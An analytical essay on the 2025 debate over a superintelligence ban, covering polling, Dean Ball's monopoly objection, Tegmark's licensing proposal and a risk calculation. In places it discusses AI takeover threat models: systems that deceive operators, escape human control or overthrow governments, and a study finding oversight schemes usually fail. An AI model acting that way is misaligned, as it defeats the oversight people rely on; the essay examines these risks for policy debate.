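Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. They then read that several companies intend to build it, and that many researchers think it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. The description ended with a balanced sentence about proponents promising enormous benefits and critics warning of extreme risks, but the mention of weeks probably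 made some respondents more nervous.

Sixty-four percent took a cautious position on whether anyone should develop such a system. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The 30 percent wanted something stricter than FLI did. The 34 percent held a view close to the Statement's, though the answer they chose didn't require scientific consensus or public support.

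The Future of Life Institute's other headline figure is less solid. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 percent supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but those respondents had chosen the answer "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette put 16 percent of adults in its "bought in" category for superhuman AI, which also includes people who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes. That answer describes the situation in 2025 at least as well as "as quickly as possible" does. When Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, he was counting those people, and everyone who was unsure, as agreeing with him. Even with the larger figure of 16 percent, the 64 percent on the other side are still a majority of four to one.

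Other answers suggest that many respondents had no particular method in mind. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and only 12 percent opposed strong regulation. Almost two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. Yet even more supported treating AI like ordinary software, with fairly light rules, so quite a few people must have backed both.

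Bryson Gillette did not ask about inspections, penalties, a treaty or an enforcing body. The closest question was who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, and international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked highest. Scientific organisations can advise, but they cannot make a company or a country stop. The survey is decent evidence that Americans wanted the result FLI wanted, but it did not measure what they would accept to get it, and support for a policy often shrinks once a pollster mentions the drawbacks.

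When asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 65 percent of respondents thought the concentration of power in whoever created it was a good one. The ban's critics share this worry.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball's response on X to the Statement became the best-known version of the charge that a ban would require unchecked global power. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He had advised the White House on technology policy and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Mowshowitz, he called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that nobody would feel good about signing a version detailed enough to put into practice.

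Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes some of Ball's reasoning. He asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. If nobody can, he argued, scientists will never reach the consensus that the Statement requires unless someone is allowed to do the forbidden research. Governments would therefore have to create a "sanctioned venue and institution" for it, and the arrangement would have to be global, because otherwise someone outside it would build a superintelligence as soon as that became possible. Ball concluded that a consortium of governments would have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", noting that governments already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence".

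Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. The White House was impatient with such warnings at the time. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed talk of existential risk, and its AI czar, David Sacks, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering.

Ball's argument conflates the power to stop everyone else from building superintelligence with the power to build it. One body need not have both. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants around the world, but it makes no bombs and runs no power stations. It answers to a board of member states and can only report violators, so its global power is hardly unchecked. If a ban's enforcer were similarly limited, Ball's description would be badly wrong.

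His description fits a superintelligence's builder much better. A laboratory that made a controllable superintelligence might be impossible for anyone to check, since its owners would have a cleverer adviser than their overseers did. In a debate with Tegmark the following month, which Shapira hosted under the title *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball described the danger as a monopoly and perhaps "a global governmental cartel". The sanctioned research monopoly is the strongest part of his charge, but it depends on whether anyone has to build a superintelligence to find out whether one is safe.

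Ball was probably right that many signatories would have refused a more specific text. Beck would surely not have endorsed any world agency. But this counts against the Statement only if carrying it out requires a world agency. Its defenders could equally say that Beck signed because he had another approach in mind.

### Aims first, methods later

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the vagueness. He argued that people can usefully declare what they want first and work out specific plans afterwards, because the declaration creates common knowledge. Everyone who cares about the matter learns that many others care too, and that those others also know this.

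The text supports this reading up to a point. FLI wrote in the preamble that it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. But the next line calls for a prohibition, which goes further than registering opposition. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, drew the same distinction in its newsletter. It had organised a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023 to establish that experts were worried, whereas FLI had written its pause letter that year to demand a particular policy. The Center thought the new Statement both expressed a consensus about the risks and called for action. Alexander's defence adequately covers the expression of consensus, but Ball was objecting to the call for action.

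Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. Abolitionists certainly didn't wait for a detailed plan before calling slavery wrong. The comparison is less comfortable for the signatories than it looks, though. Britain enforced its ban on the slave trade with warships, and from 1845 it claimed the right to seize Brazilian slave ships whether or not Brazil agreed. Most people today would say that the coercion was justified. Still, a campaign that began with petitions ended with one great power policing the oceans, and the early petitioners had no say in that. (It did not end in a world government either, which is a point against Ball.)

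Alexander also disputed Ball's assumptions about the form a ban would take. Ball replied that Alexander's version sounded like "an entirely different policy outcome" from the one he thought the Statement suggested. Both could be right, because the Statement doesn't specify how a ban would work. It fits both mild and harsh policies, so readers tend to judge whichever policy they imagine. This made it easy to collect signatures from both Beck and Robinson, but it also meant the signatories couldn't cite the text against Ball when he assumed the harshest version.

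Alexander's harder question was why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball himself says that if nobody coordinates, somebody will build a superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. A reader who thinks that would probably kill everyone should prefer the consortium, however unpleasant. Ball considers catastrophe possible but unlikely, and on that view it makes sense to worry more about the consortium. Alexander's question therefore does not defeat Ball's argument, but anyone who says a ban would concentrate too much power also has to say how dangerous the alternative is.

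Tegmark defended the vagueness by arguing that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and added that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that child labour restrictions are easier to implement but doubted that this mattered, since the principle seemed to him the same.

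Tegmark used the comparison with child labour bans only to argue that people can demand a ban before defining its terms. The comparison supports that argument, but it is a poor guide to how much force a superintelligence ban would need, which matters a good deal for the authoritarianism charge. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and created four inspectors to enforce the rule. Parliament settled the definitions when it wrote the law, as Tegmark would expect. Britain could protect British children without permission from anyone else, and the law did some good from the start even though plenty of mill owners cheated. Many millions of children around the world still work today, yet few people conclude that the bans were pointless. By its advocates' own reasoning, a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate cheating on anything like that scale.

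### Does a ban need a central power?

A participant named Simeon challenged Ball's central assumption, arguing that societies ban technologies they consider unsafe all the time without concentrating power in one place. He added that developers can prove something is safe before they build it, so no sanctioned laboratory would have to build it first. In his view, Ball had picked an arrangement far worse than necessary, when others would give as much safety with less centralisation.

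Gene editing is a good example for Simeon's side. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. National law and professional disgrace have apparently kept most other scientists from following him, with no world agency involved.

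But He Jiankui made the gene-edited twins before anyone stopped him, and the world survived that failure. A decentralised ban also depends on its weakest regulator. If 190 countries each judged safety in their own way, a developer would look for the regulator that was easiest to satisfy. Countries could agree on a common standard, but somebody would have to check that each regulator applied it. That would be more centralised than the arrangements for gene editing, but still far from unchecked power.

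Mowshowitz agreed with Simeon's conclusion but corrected one of the premises. He doesn't think anybody can prove that a superintelligence is safe, but he thinks developers can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. He accepts some risk because never building one would also have downsides. This standard is more realistic than proof, but it brings back some of the discretion that worried Ball. Without a proof to settle the matter, people will disagree about which risks are acceptable, and whoever decides would be making an enormous decision on everyone else's behalf.

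Mowshowitz complained that Ball and Krishnan offered a false choice. As he understood them, the world could either build superintelligence as soon as possible or submit to a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". He added that nobody would find a third option if people couldn't oppose the first without critics accusing them of wanting the second.

The complaint is fair, but Mowshowitz did not describe a third option either. FLI eventually did. In September 2026 its chief executive responded to a week of speeches about AI at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to take four steps:

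- Make AI companies obtain a licence before they develop a system and again before they release it, by guaranteeing that it is safe and controllable.
- Hold the companies liable for harm, and make executives criminally liable if the harm is significant.
- Halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.
- Shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the national market.

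Aguirre named no global body and no sanctioned laboratory. The first two steps are ordinary national regulation, though severe, and voters in a democracy could repeal them. Market exclusion gives a large economy some leverage over foreign companies without inspections or military strikes, since a company that can't sell in America or Europe will struggle to pay for its chips. This counts heavily against the claim that the signatories could only have been asking for unchecked global power, because the organisation that wrote the Statement later asked for these measures instead.

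It does not show that the four steps would prevent superintelligence. The threat of losing customers would not deter an army, which has none. A company could also carry out recursive self-improvement in private for a long time before selling anything. To enforce the third step at home, a government would therefore need inspectors inside the laboratories, and it would have no way to enforce the step abroad. Ball could fairly reply that FLI had avoided a world authority by proposing a ban with gaps.

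Aguirre's list also affects the argument over Krishnan's "Stop AI" label. Mowshowitz had read the Statement narrowly, as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. He pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at a human level, any time soon. If Krishnan was right, a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development for several years. This was a good answer in October 2025, but eleven months later FLI wanted countries to halt some research immediately.

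Some signatories had wanted a broader ban from the start. One of them, commenting on a copy of Mowshowitz's post on another site, thought the ban should also cover AGI, because anyone who had it could reach superintelligence by adding hardware. Another reader replied that the Statement was not meant to do this, and that too few people yet agreed on stopping AGI. Krishnan exaggerated when he said the signatories wanted to stop all AI, but he could reasonably expect pressure to widen the ban.

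### The trouble with "until"

Ball wrote in reply to Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The condition about proving safety concerned him because he did not understand how existing research could continue under it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, because he had assumed that FLI added the condition as a compromise to make the Statement more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz thought most readers would see it that way too. He also suspected that Ball was mistaken about his own position and would have objected to a permanent ban on other grounds.

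Ball's position is more coherent than it sounds. Nobody has a reason to run a sanctioned laboratory under a permanent ban, because no decision depends on its results. A conditional prohibition creates a reason, at least if the tests for lifting it require building superintelligence. By setting conditions for lifting the ban, FLI made room for a body with the exclusive right to try to meet them.

But his remark undercuts the rest of his charge. A permanent ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and for longer than a conditional one. If Ball could have accepted a permanent ban, the global enforcer can't have been his main concern. Anyone who does fear the enforcer should prefer the conditional version, because it gives enforcement an end point, even if a distant one.

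FLI could have answered much of this objection by adding a sentence saying that the research needed to lift the ban should go ahead in many laboratories at once, on systems well short of superintelligence, with the results open to all. Such research might not be enough to settle the question, but the added sentence would have made the Statement much harder to read as a plan for a monopoly.

### Incremental work instead

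Ball's objection to the Statement was partly about priorities. He told Tegmark that he would rather do practical, incremental work that makes good outcomes somewhat more likely. He agreed that the existing race between a few private companies was less than ideal, and he did not defend it. His alternative to a ban was therefore gradual improvement, which is more attractive than the alternative Mowshowitz attributed to him. Mowshowitz welcomed such work but did not expect it to be enough, and saw no reason why it should crowd out bolder demands.

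Critics outside the exchange were more concerned with whether a ban could work. Paul Roetzer, the head of the Marketing AI Institute, thought AI definitely needed regulation but doubted that the great powers could currently negotiate it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the launch, described FLI's effort as "ultimately futile" and the proposed ban as "misguided and potentially dangerous". As in 2023, critics held both that a ban would fail and that it would do harm. Roetzer's doubt is the more serious objection to the Statement, and it also applies to Ball's consortium, because governments that can't agree on a treaty are unlikely to set up a joint laboratory with a monopoly on superintelligence.

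Several signatories gave reasons that sound much like Ball's. One scientist who signed wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence was a goal set by "a privileged few" with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them. *The perpetual technological cage* says its author signed because, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Kokotajlo recalled people at OpenAI saying that the company had to sell the public on AGI, or the public would get angry and not let them build it. These signatories thought the companies already had unaccountable power, and they wanted a ban to take some of it away.

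Ball would answer that a company can't send soldiers. That is a real difference, and it is why he would rather have several competing companies in charge than one group of governments. The signatories could reply that voters can remove at least some governments, but nobody outside OpenAI votes on what it builds. Ball offered to debate the question with Tegmark in person, and they did so in November.

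## November 2025: the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball

Ball and Tegmark debated on Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity. Its host, Shapira, asked them whether governments should ban superintelligence until the world meets the Statement's two conditions. Ball had made his objections in short posts on X, and now had more than an hour and a half to explain how a well-meant ban could lead to a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark spent much of that time defending a proposal that sounded much milder than a ban.

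### How a ban could create a monopoly

Ball began by arguing that a ban on superintelligence would need a statute, just as the regulation of aircraft and medicines does, and that the statute would have to define superintelligence. He doubted that anyone could write a definition that didn't also outlaw things most people would want. He asked listeners to imagine a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and made a century of progress in several sciences in five or ten years. It reasons about law and writes code better than any human, and it speeds up AI research. Ball expected something like this to exist by about 2030, without the dangers that worry Tegmark.

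The Statement's definition might not cover that system, because it requires AI to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and a system could excel at mathematics and law but be bad at running a company. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ball predicted that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, without any new architecture. Solving it would not by itself make a system superintelligent under the Statement's definition.

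Officials need a test they can apply before a system exists. Ball predicted that in practice they would go by model generation. OpenAI was then selling GPT-5, so they would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because somebody had decided it was too scary. A compute threshold would be a more precise rule of the same sort, and Ball told 80,000 Hours that such thresholds were going to "age really poorly". So most of the definition problem comes from having to use a proxy. Even if legislators agreed on what superintelligence means, officials would be enforcing a cruder rule that also stopped harmless work.

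Ball then returned to his October argument, using the hypothetical that GPT-7 was now illegal. He argued that governments would have to exempt one approved group from the ban to find out whether the forbidden system was safe, and that this group would become a global monopoly or cartel. Speculation wouldn't be enough, he added, because researchers "have to actually build the thing to some extent", or at least big parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. He also doubted that countries would ever cooperate that closely, so he didn't think this danger was especially likely.

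Experience with nuclear weapons gives some support to Ball's claim about building. The United States has not exploded a warhead since 1992, and it checks its ageing stockpile with computer simulations and experiments on components. The simulations are trustworthy largely because scientists can compare them with more than a thousand earlier explosions. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, and a weak AI's good behavior is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. It is much less clear how much building "to some extent" requires. If researchers could learn enough from systems well short of superintelligence, they would need no exemption.

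More than one group could have the exemption. Several dozen laboratories in more than twenty countries handle the most dangerous viruses under the strictest biosafety rules. Governments could license several AI laboratories in rival countries in the same way and let each side inspect the other's. But the fear that justifies the ban, that one accident would kill everyone, also gives those who hold it a strong reason to want as few of these laboratories as possible, which could mean only one.

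Tegmark never replied directly to this part of the argument. Instead, he said Ball had misunderstood what sort of law he had in mind.

### An FDA for AI

Tegmark said the law would be "quite easy" to write and wouldn't need to define superintelligence. He complained that America had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, and he wanted to treat AI like everything else. A restaurant can't open until someone has checked its kitchen, and companies must satisfy a regulator before they sell medicines or aircraft or build nuclear reactors.

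Tegmark's regulator, which he called an "FDA for AI" after the US Food and Drug Administration, would work roughly as follows. Society decides which harms it won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the American government. If plausible experts think a system could cause such a harm, the company has to show that it won't, with numbers where possible. For a very powerful system, the company also has to show that people can keep it under control. Independent experts with no financial stake then weigh the harms against the benefits, and either approve the system or reject it until the company makes a better case.

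In *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's fuller transcript of the debate, Tegmark sorts AI into four classes, as regulators do with drugs. Translation software would go near the bottom because it is unlikely to cause anything worse than embarrassment. An advanced system for designing DNA would face far more scrutiny. Tegmark expected most products to pass easily and predicted a "golden age" of medical treatments and self-driving cars. He thought the rules would noticeably slow only the race to superintelligence, where "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet", and said he would happily wait twenty years for one.

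Tegmark wanted to put the burden of proof on companies mainly because nobody can list every danger beforehand. He used the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. He said a law against medicines with that effect would be foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. He thought it better to make companies run trials and report whatever side effects they find.

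Tegmark said thalidomide had injured more than 100,000 American babies. In fact, it affected very few in the United States, while around ten thousand babies were born with defects elsewhere, many of them in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the drug because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. When she first refused, nobody had yet connected it with missing limbs. The real history helps Tegmark's case more, because Kelsey only had to decide that the evidence wasn't good enough, which is what he wants an AI regulator to do.

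Ball answered that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration can't make a manufacturer prove that a plane will never crash. It asks for positive statements about the parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and about how the manufacturer manages risk. An AI model can be used for almost anything, so Ball didn't see what the equivalent statements would be. Tegmark replied that companies could work this out for themselves, as reactor designers do. By his account, reactor designers must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before construction can start, but they can choose any design that meets the target.

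Reactor designers can do that calculation because they know how often pumps and valves fail. No such figures exist for a machine that might deceive its operators. Tegmark has tried to produce some. He and three students at MIT studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AIs help people supervise stronger ones, and he said it failed 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. A regulator that accepted such numbers would reject every application. Ball saw the missing evidence as a reason not to have the regulator, while Tegmark thought superintelligence should not be built without that evidence.

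Ball preferred to rely mainly on the courts. He said developers should be free to release new technology unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, and that people harmed by it can sue. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded the point and added that even a pandemic might do $100 trillion of damage, far more than OpenAI could ever pay. He agreed that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond lawsuits, but he wanted that policy to target physical bottlenecks, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. He thought standards for general AI models could develop from experience over the next decade or longer.

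Tegmark asked, "Maybe after superintelligence?" Ball replied, "Maybe. Yes." Anyone who shares Tegmark's fears would find that answer disqualifying. Learning from mistakes worked well enough for cars, as Tegmark acknowledged, because people who survived the early accidents could invent seat belts. DNA screening also does little about an AI that has escaped human control by some other route.

Ball does accept some regulation in advance. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, and its results in biology and computer security persuaded him that some of those risks were close. The following year he supported a narrower bill, SB 53. He wants to see how an ability could lead to a specific harm before he supports restricting it, and he has never seen a convincing account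 of how AI would cause extinction. Tegmark thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

### What the regulator might become

Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban, and Tegmark agreed that other industries had inspired it. Ball objected to licensing on different grounds. He argued that a regulator for such a general technology would need either very broad powers or very narrow ones, and he doubted that democratic politics would keep them narrow. He said AI would threaten many people's jobs and businesses, and that those people would use the regulator "as a cudgel" against technology he thinks would be good for the world.

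This is a form of regulatory capture, in which interested parties use a regulator for ends other than its stated purpose. Economists usually worry that the regulated companies will capture the regulator. Ball worried more about other interested parties, and had explained why in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), where he imagined what might have happened if SB 1047 had become law.

The bill, as it then stood, would have created a small Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from AI companies. In Ball's story no catastrophe occurs, and the staff have little to do except file paperwork. Then parents start using AI to teach their children at home. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions, among the most powerful groups in California politics, demand action. The Division oversees the general models that do the teaching. Under pressure from legislators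 who control its budget, it reexamines the certificates and finds that a company's "reasonable" assurance of safety is open to argument. It demands internal records and perhaps sues. Legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. A regulator meant to prevent catastrophes has ended up protecting schools from competition, though nobody in the story broke the law or set out to stop AI.

The story is believable but hypothetical, since the governor vetoed SB 1047. Some evidence suggests that pressure of this kind can have the same result without a special regulator. Nevada and Illinois did not need a frontier AI agency to restrict the use of chatbots for therapy. Ball described those restrictions to 80,000 Hours as "ugly interest group politics". One of Ball's readers replied to the 2024 article that if there is no regulator when a scandal breaks, frightened politicians will probably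 pass something broader and worse.

A union that keeps AI out of schools isn't a tyranny, because voters can elect people who will reverse the policy. Ball needs a further step to get from capture to tyranny, and he described where that step might lead when Shapira asked him about his nightmare scenario.

Ball feared what he called a rentier state. The term usually means a government that lives off something valuable it controls, such as oil, and so depends little on its people's work or taxes. In Ball's version, which he compared to the Middle Ages, a few people without democratic legitimacy control the decisive technology, which is also a tool of violence. Below them is a middle class of rent-seekers, whose legal protections let them collect an income. Everyone else belongs to a large underclass with very little power over their own lives. Ball thought this outcome "very likely" and said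 that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make it substantially more likely.

Ball didn't explain the connection in the debate, but his remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest one. A captured regulator could create the protected middle class. If AI can do all of a lawyer's work but the law still requires a human to appear in court, human lawyers can charge for appearing. Licensing could also strengthen the few at the top by keeping out competitors, especially developers of open models that anyone can download. Ball went into AI policy partly to defend open models, because he saw them as a check on companies that might one day be worth $50 trillion. He admitted he might be wrong about open models. He worried more broadly that rules written before anyone understood the technology would lock society into a bad arrangement.

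Shapira asked whether this was worse than losing the AI race to China. "Basically tyranny," replied Ball, the main drafter of an American plan for winning that race. He said a world in which China was the dominant technological power would be bad, but it wasn't his nightmare. His answer means that even full Chinese compliance with a ban wouldn't satisfy him, because it would make the enforcer even more powerful.

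Yet a rentier state could easily arise without a ban or a licence. Ball himself said that AI would challenge the nation-state whatever happened. If three companies owned all the best AI and nobody regulated them, their owners might become like medieval lords. Tegmark said that some of the Statement's signatories had signed for this reason. He said that people like Bernie Sanders feared an enormous concentration of power in "a tiny clique in San Francisco", with everyone else dependent on its handouts. Both sides fear much the same society. Ball would have to show that it is more likely with licensing than without, and he gave reasons for thinking so but did not estimate how much more likely.

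### The Supreme Court test

Ball conceded a point that narrows his charge considerably. He imagined a law requiring a fixed group, such as the Supreme Court justices, to vote publicly on a single question about every new frontier model: whether it was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but he said he "wouldn't be particularly concerned" about the outcome. He gave the example of a future GPT-7 that was good for society but put many people out of work. He expected the justices to vote nine to nothing that it was not about to take over the world. He thought a panel of union representatives and other interested groups might block it if asked the vaguer question of whether it was dangerous or bad for the economy.

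So Ball objects to broad mandates that organised groups can redirect to their own purposes, not to every public body that can stop an AI release. The justices would have one narrow question and no laboratory of their own, and their votes would be public. This distinction is sensible and gives anyone drafting a ban a useful goal.

Tegmark came close to accepting it. He agreed that these decisions could become very political, but he separated the question of whether there should be any safety standards from the harder question of which ones to include. He said he would be "very happy" to start with one light requirement. Before launching a model, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that the model would not overthrow the US government. This requirement is nearly the question Ball would put to the Supreme Court, and it is far narrower than Tegmark's opening proposal, in which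 experts would weigh all the harms and benefits of a product to the American people and could certainly consider unemployment.

Tegmark and Ball still disagreed about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Ball's justices would stop a model only if they thought it likely to take over the world, so they would presumably let through one they didn't understand. Under Tegmark's rule, that lack of understanding would count against the company. The difference would matter little for an ordinary chatbot, but it could determine whether the first system that might be superintelligent is allowed.

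A test of control might also lead the government to judge an AI's values, which Ball opposes on separate grounds. He argues in *2023*, a 2026 essay about his early thinking on AI, that choosing a model's values is an act of expression, so the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects it. On this view, officials may not decide which models count as properly "aligned". This is a serious objection to any regulator that would refuse a licence because it disliked a model's politics, but it has much less force against one that only checks whether a model will let people switch it off.

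Ball told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer several private bodies to supervise the leading AI companies, under government charters and with occasional government audits. They would work rather like bank supervisors, who can warn a bank about a practice that is legal but might get out of hand. He thought interest groups such as teachers' unions would find it harder to take over private bodies than the government, because the government has so many other powers and so many groups pressuring it. But private supervisors can be captured too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave excellent grades to bad mortgage investments, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings.

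### A ban or a licence?

In closing, Ball correctly remarked that Tegmark "did not spend that much time defending the actual" Statement. Tegmark again defended its vagueness as deliberate, but he spoke mostly about licensing. It is less clear whether he had abandoned the ban.

In the short run, both licensing and the Statement's prohibition would block superintelligence, because licensing requires a convincing safety case and no company can yet make one. Licensing goes further than the Statement in also requiring approval for AI systems that are nowhere near superintelligent. Most of these would face only light rules, but a regulator would have to decide which ones. Licensing also drops the Statement's condition of strong public support, so a panel of experts could approve a superintelligence that most people didn't want.

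Tegmark's proposal answers much of Ball's worry about definitions, because a legislature can define overthrowing a government more easily than it can define superintelligence. Officials would still have plenty of discretion in deciding which systems might plausibly overthrow a government and how much evidence is enough, but the law wouldn't automatically forbid Ball's brilliant mathematician.

How well the proposal answers the monopoly argument depends on when a company needs its licence. If it needs one only to release a product, as a restaurant does, any company could build a superintelligence and test it in private, so there would be no monopoly. But by Tegmark's own account this would be reckless, because a machine that nobody can control could do harm before its release. Elsewhere in the debate he said the answer was to make sure "no one is allowed to build it before it can be controlled".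 He also compared recursive self-improvement with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which need approval before they begin. If companies need a licence before they build, they face the problem Ball raised, because they must prove the safety of something they aren't allowed to make.

Even then, the puzzle is less sinister under licensing than under a ban with a single exemption, because any company that satisfied the regulator could go ahead, and rivals could challenge its evidence. Only a handful of very rich companies might be able to afford the work, which would worry Ball, but they would still be competing with each other.

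Licensing by one country doesn't need a global authority either, although by itself it doesn't stop anyone abroad. Tegmark thought China would stop its own companies. He distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which countries win by building tools they can control, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence they can't control. China's leaders like control, he said, and would never let a company build something that might overthrow them. He said Elon Musk had told him about warning senior Chinese officials, at a meeting in 2023, that a superintelligence would end up running China. By Tegmark's account, the officials looked unhappy, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month or so.

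If Tegmark is right about China's motives, each government would restrain its own companies and Ball's global cartel would be unnecessary. But the anecdote isn't strong evidence about those motives. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, and its 2023 rules on generative AI mostly concern the content chatbots produce. A government that wants obedient chatbots might still risk building a superintelligence if it thought its own engineers could keep control. Tegmark did not say what would happen if some other country took that risk.

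Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, signed the Statement but did not find the FDA comparison attractive, because he values bottom-up experimentation and thinks patients should be free to try unproven medicines. He wrote that he might reluctantly accept an FDA for AI if nothing better were available. It seemed to him that everybody's preference for this analogy supported Ball's point that it would be hard to turn the Statement into good policy.

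### The odds

Shapira thought the real disagreement was about how dangerous AI is, and asked both men to estimate the risk. Ball put the chance that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at less than 1 percent, "0.01% or something like that". Shapira later gave Ball's figure as 0.1 percent, ten times higher. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball afterwards wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he didn't consider the concept serious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" if companies could keep launching whatever they liked, but he was fairly optimistic overall because he expected governments to step in.

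The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since people could lose control of an AI that then killed nobody. But they differ by a factor of about nine thousand, and most of that gap comes from different beliefs about what intelligence can do.

Ball gives his reasons in his essay *2023*. He expects machines more intelligent than humans, probably within a decade, but thinks intelligence alone achieves less than people like Yudkowsky suppose. His example is a dry planet that is about to get rain. No mind could work out exactly where every river and lake would be fifty years later without waiting to see. He argues that much of biology and economics is like this, so a superintelligence would still need slow experiments, money, and secrets that nobody has written down. He thinks it would fail to conquer the world even if it wanted to. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to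 the essay, objects that an AI doesn't have to be all-knowing or all-powerful to wipe people out, only better than they are. That seems right as far as it goes, since human dictators have taken over countries without being able to make predictions of this kind.

Ball also suspected that if a leading company's model seemed likely to overthrow the government, the company wouldn't release it and would probably call the authorities instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released their drug either if they had known what it did. Ball has since joined one of the leading companies, OpenAI, as its Head of Strategic Futures, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*.

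A simple illustrative calculation, which neither man proposed, shows how much depends on these numbers. A ban is worth its risk if the fall in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad a catastrophe would be, is greater than the rise in the chance of tyranny, multiplied by how bad tyranny would be.

Suppose that Ball and Tegmark agree about enforcement, and both think a ban would halve the chance of catastrophe but add five percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. Suppose they also think tyranny would be half as bad as catastrophe, so the added risk of tyranny is as bad as a 2.5-point increase in the chance of catastrophe.

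| Chance of catastrophe without a ban | Fall if a ban halves it | Cost in added tyranny | Is the ban worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball) | 0.005 points | 2.5 points | No, the cost is 500 times the benefit |
| 0.1% (Shapira's figure for Ball) | 0.05 points | 2.5 points | No, the cost is 50 times the benefit |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | Neither better nor worse |
| 10% | 5 points | 2.5 points | Yes, the benefit is twice the cost |
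| 90% (Tegmark) | 45 points | 2.5 points | Yes, the benefit is 18 times the cost |

Ball and Tegmark reach opposite answers without disagreeing about how anyone would enforce the ban. A better-designed ban would not resolve their disagreement either. Even if a ban removed the danger from AI entirely, Ball should reject it if it added more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of tyranny. Tegmark should accept the ban in the table even if it added almost 90 percentage points to the risk of tyranny.

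The design of a ban matters most to people between these extremes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, put the chance that AI would catastrophically escape human control at around 10 percent. At that level, a ban is worth having if it raises the risk of tyranny by five percentage points, but not if it raises it by fifteen. Someone like Wiblin therefore has good reason to care whether a treaty creates a few inspectors or a research monopoly.

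The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. A ban would delay the medical and scientific benefits that Ball expects. It would also achieve less than the table assumes if it only postponed a catastrophe until after it was lifted. But if uncontrolled competition between companies can also lead to tyranny, as some signatories believe, a ban might add very little to that danger or even reduce it.

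The table also compares a ban only with doing nothing. Ball told 80,000 Hours that taking the threat of rogue AI seriously "implies global governance", strict limits on what people may do with computers, and far more surveillance than they are used to. Wiblin wasn't convinced, and argued that someone who puts the danger at 10 percent could start with research into how AI models work inside, transparency rules, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of these were useful, but thought that a technology that could let one malicious person destroy the world would still need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is a fairly modest example of global governance.

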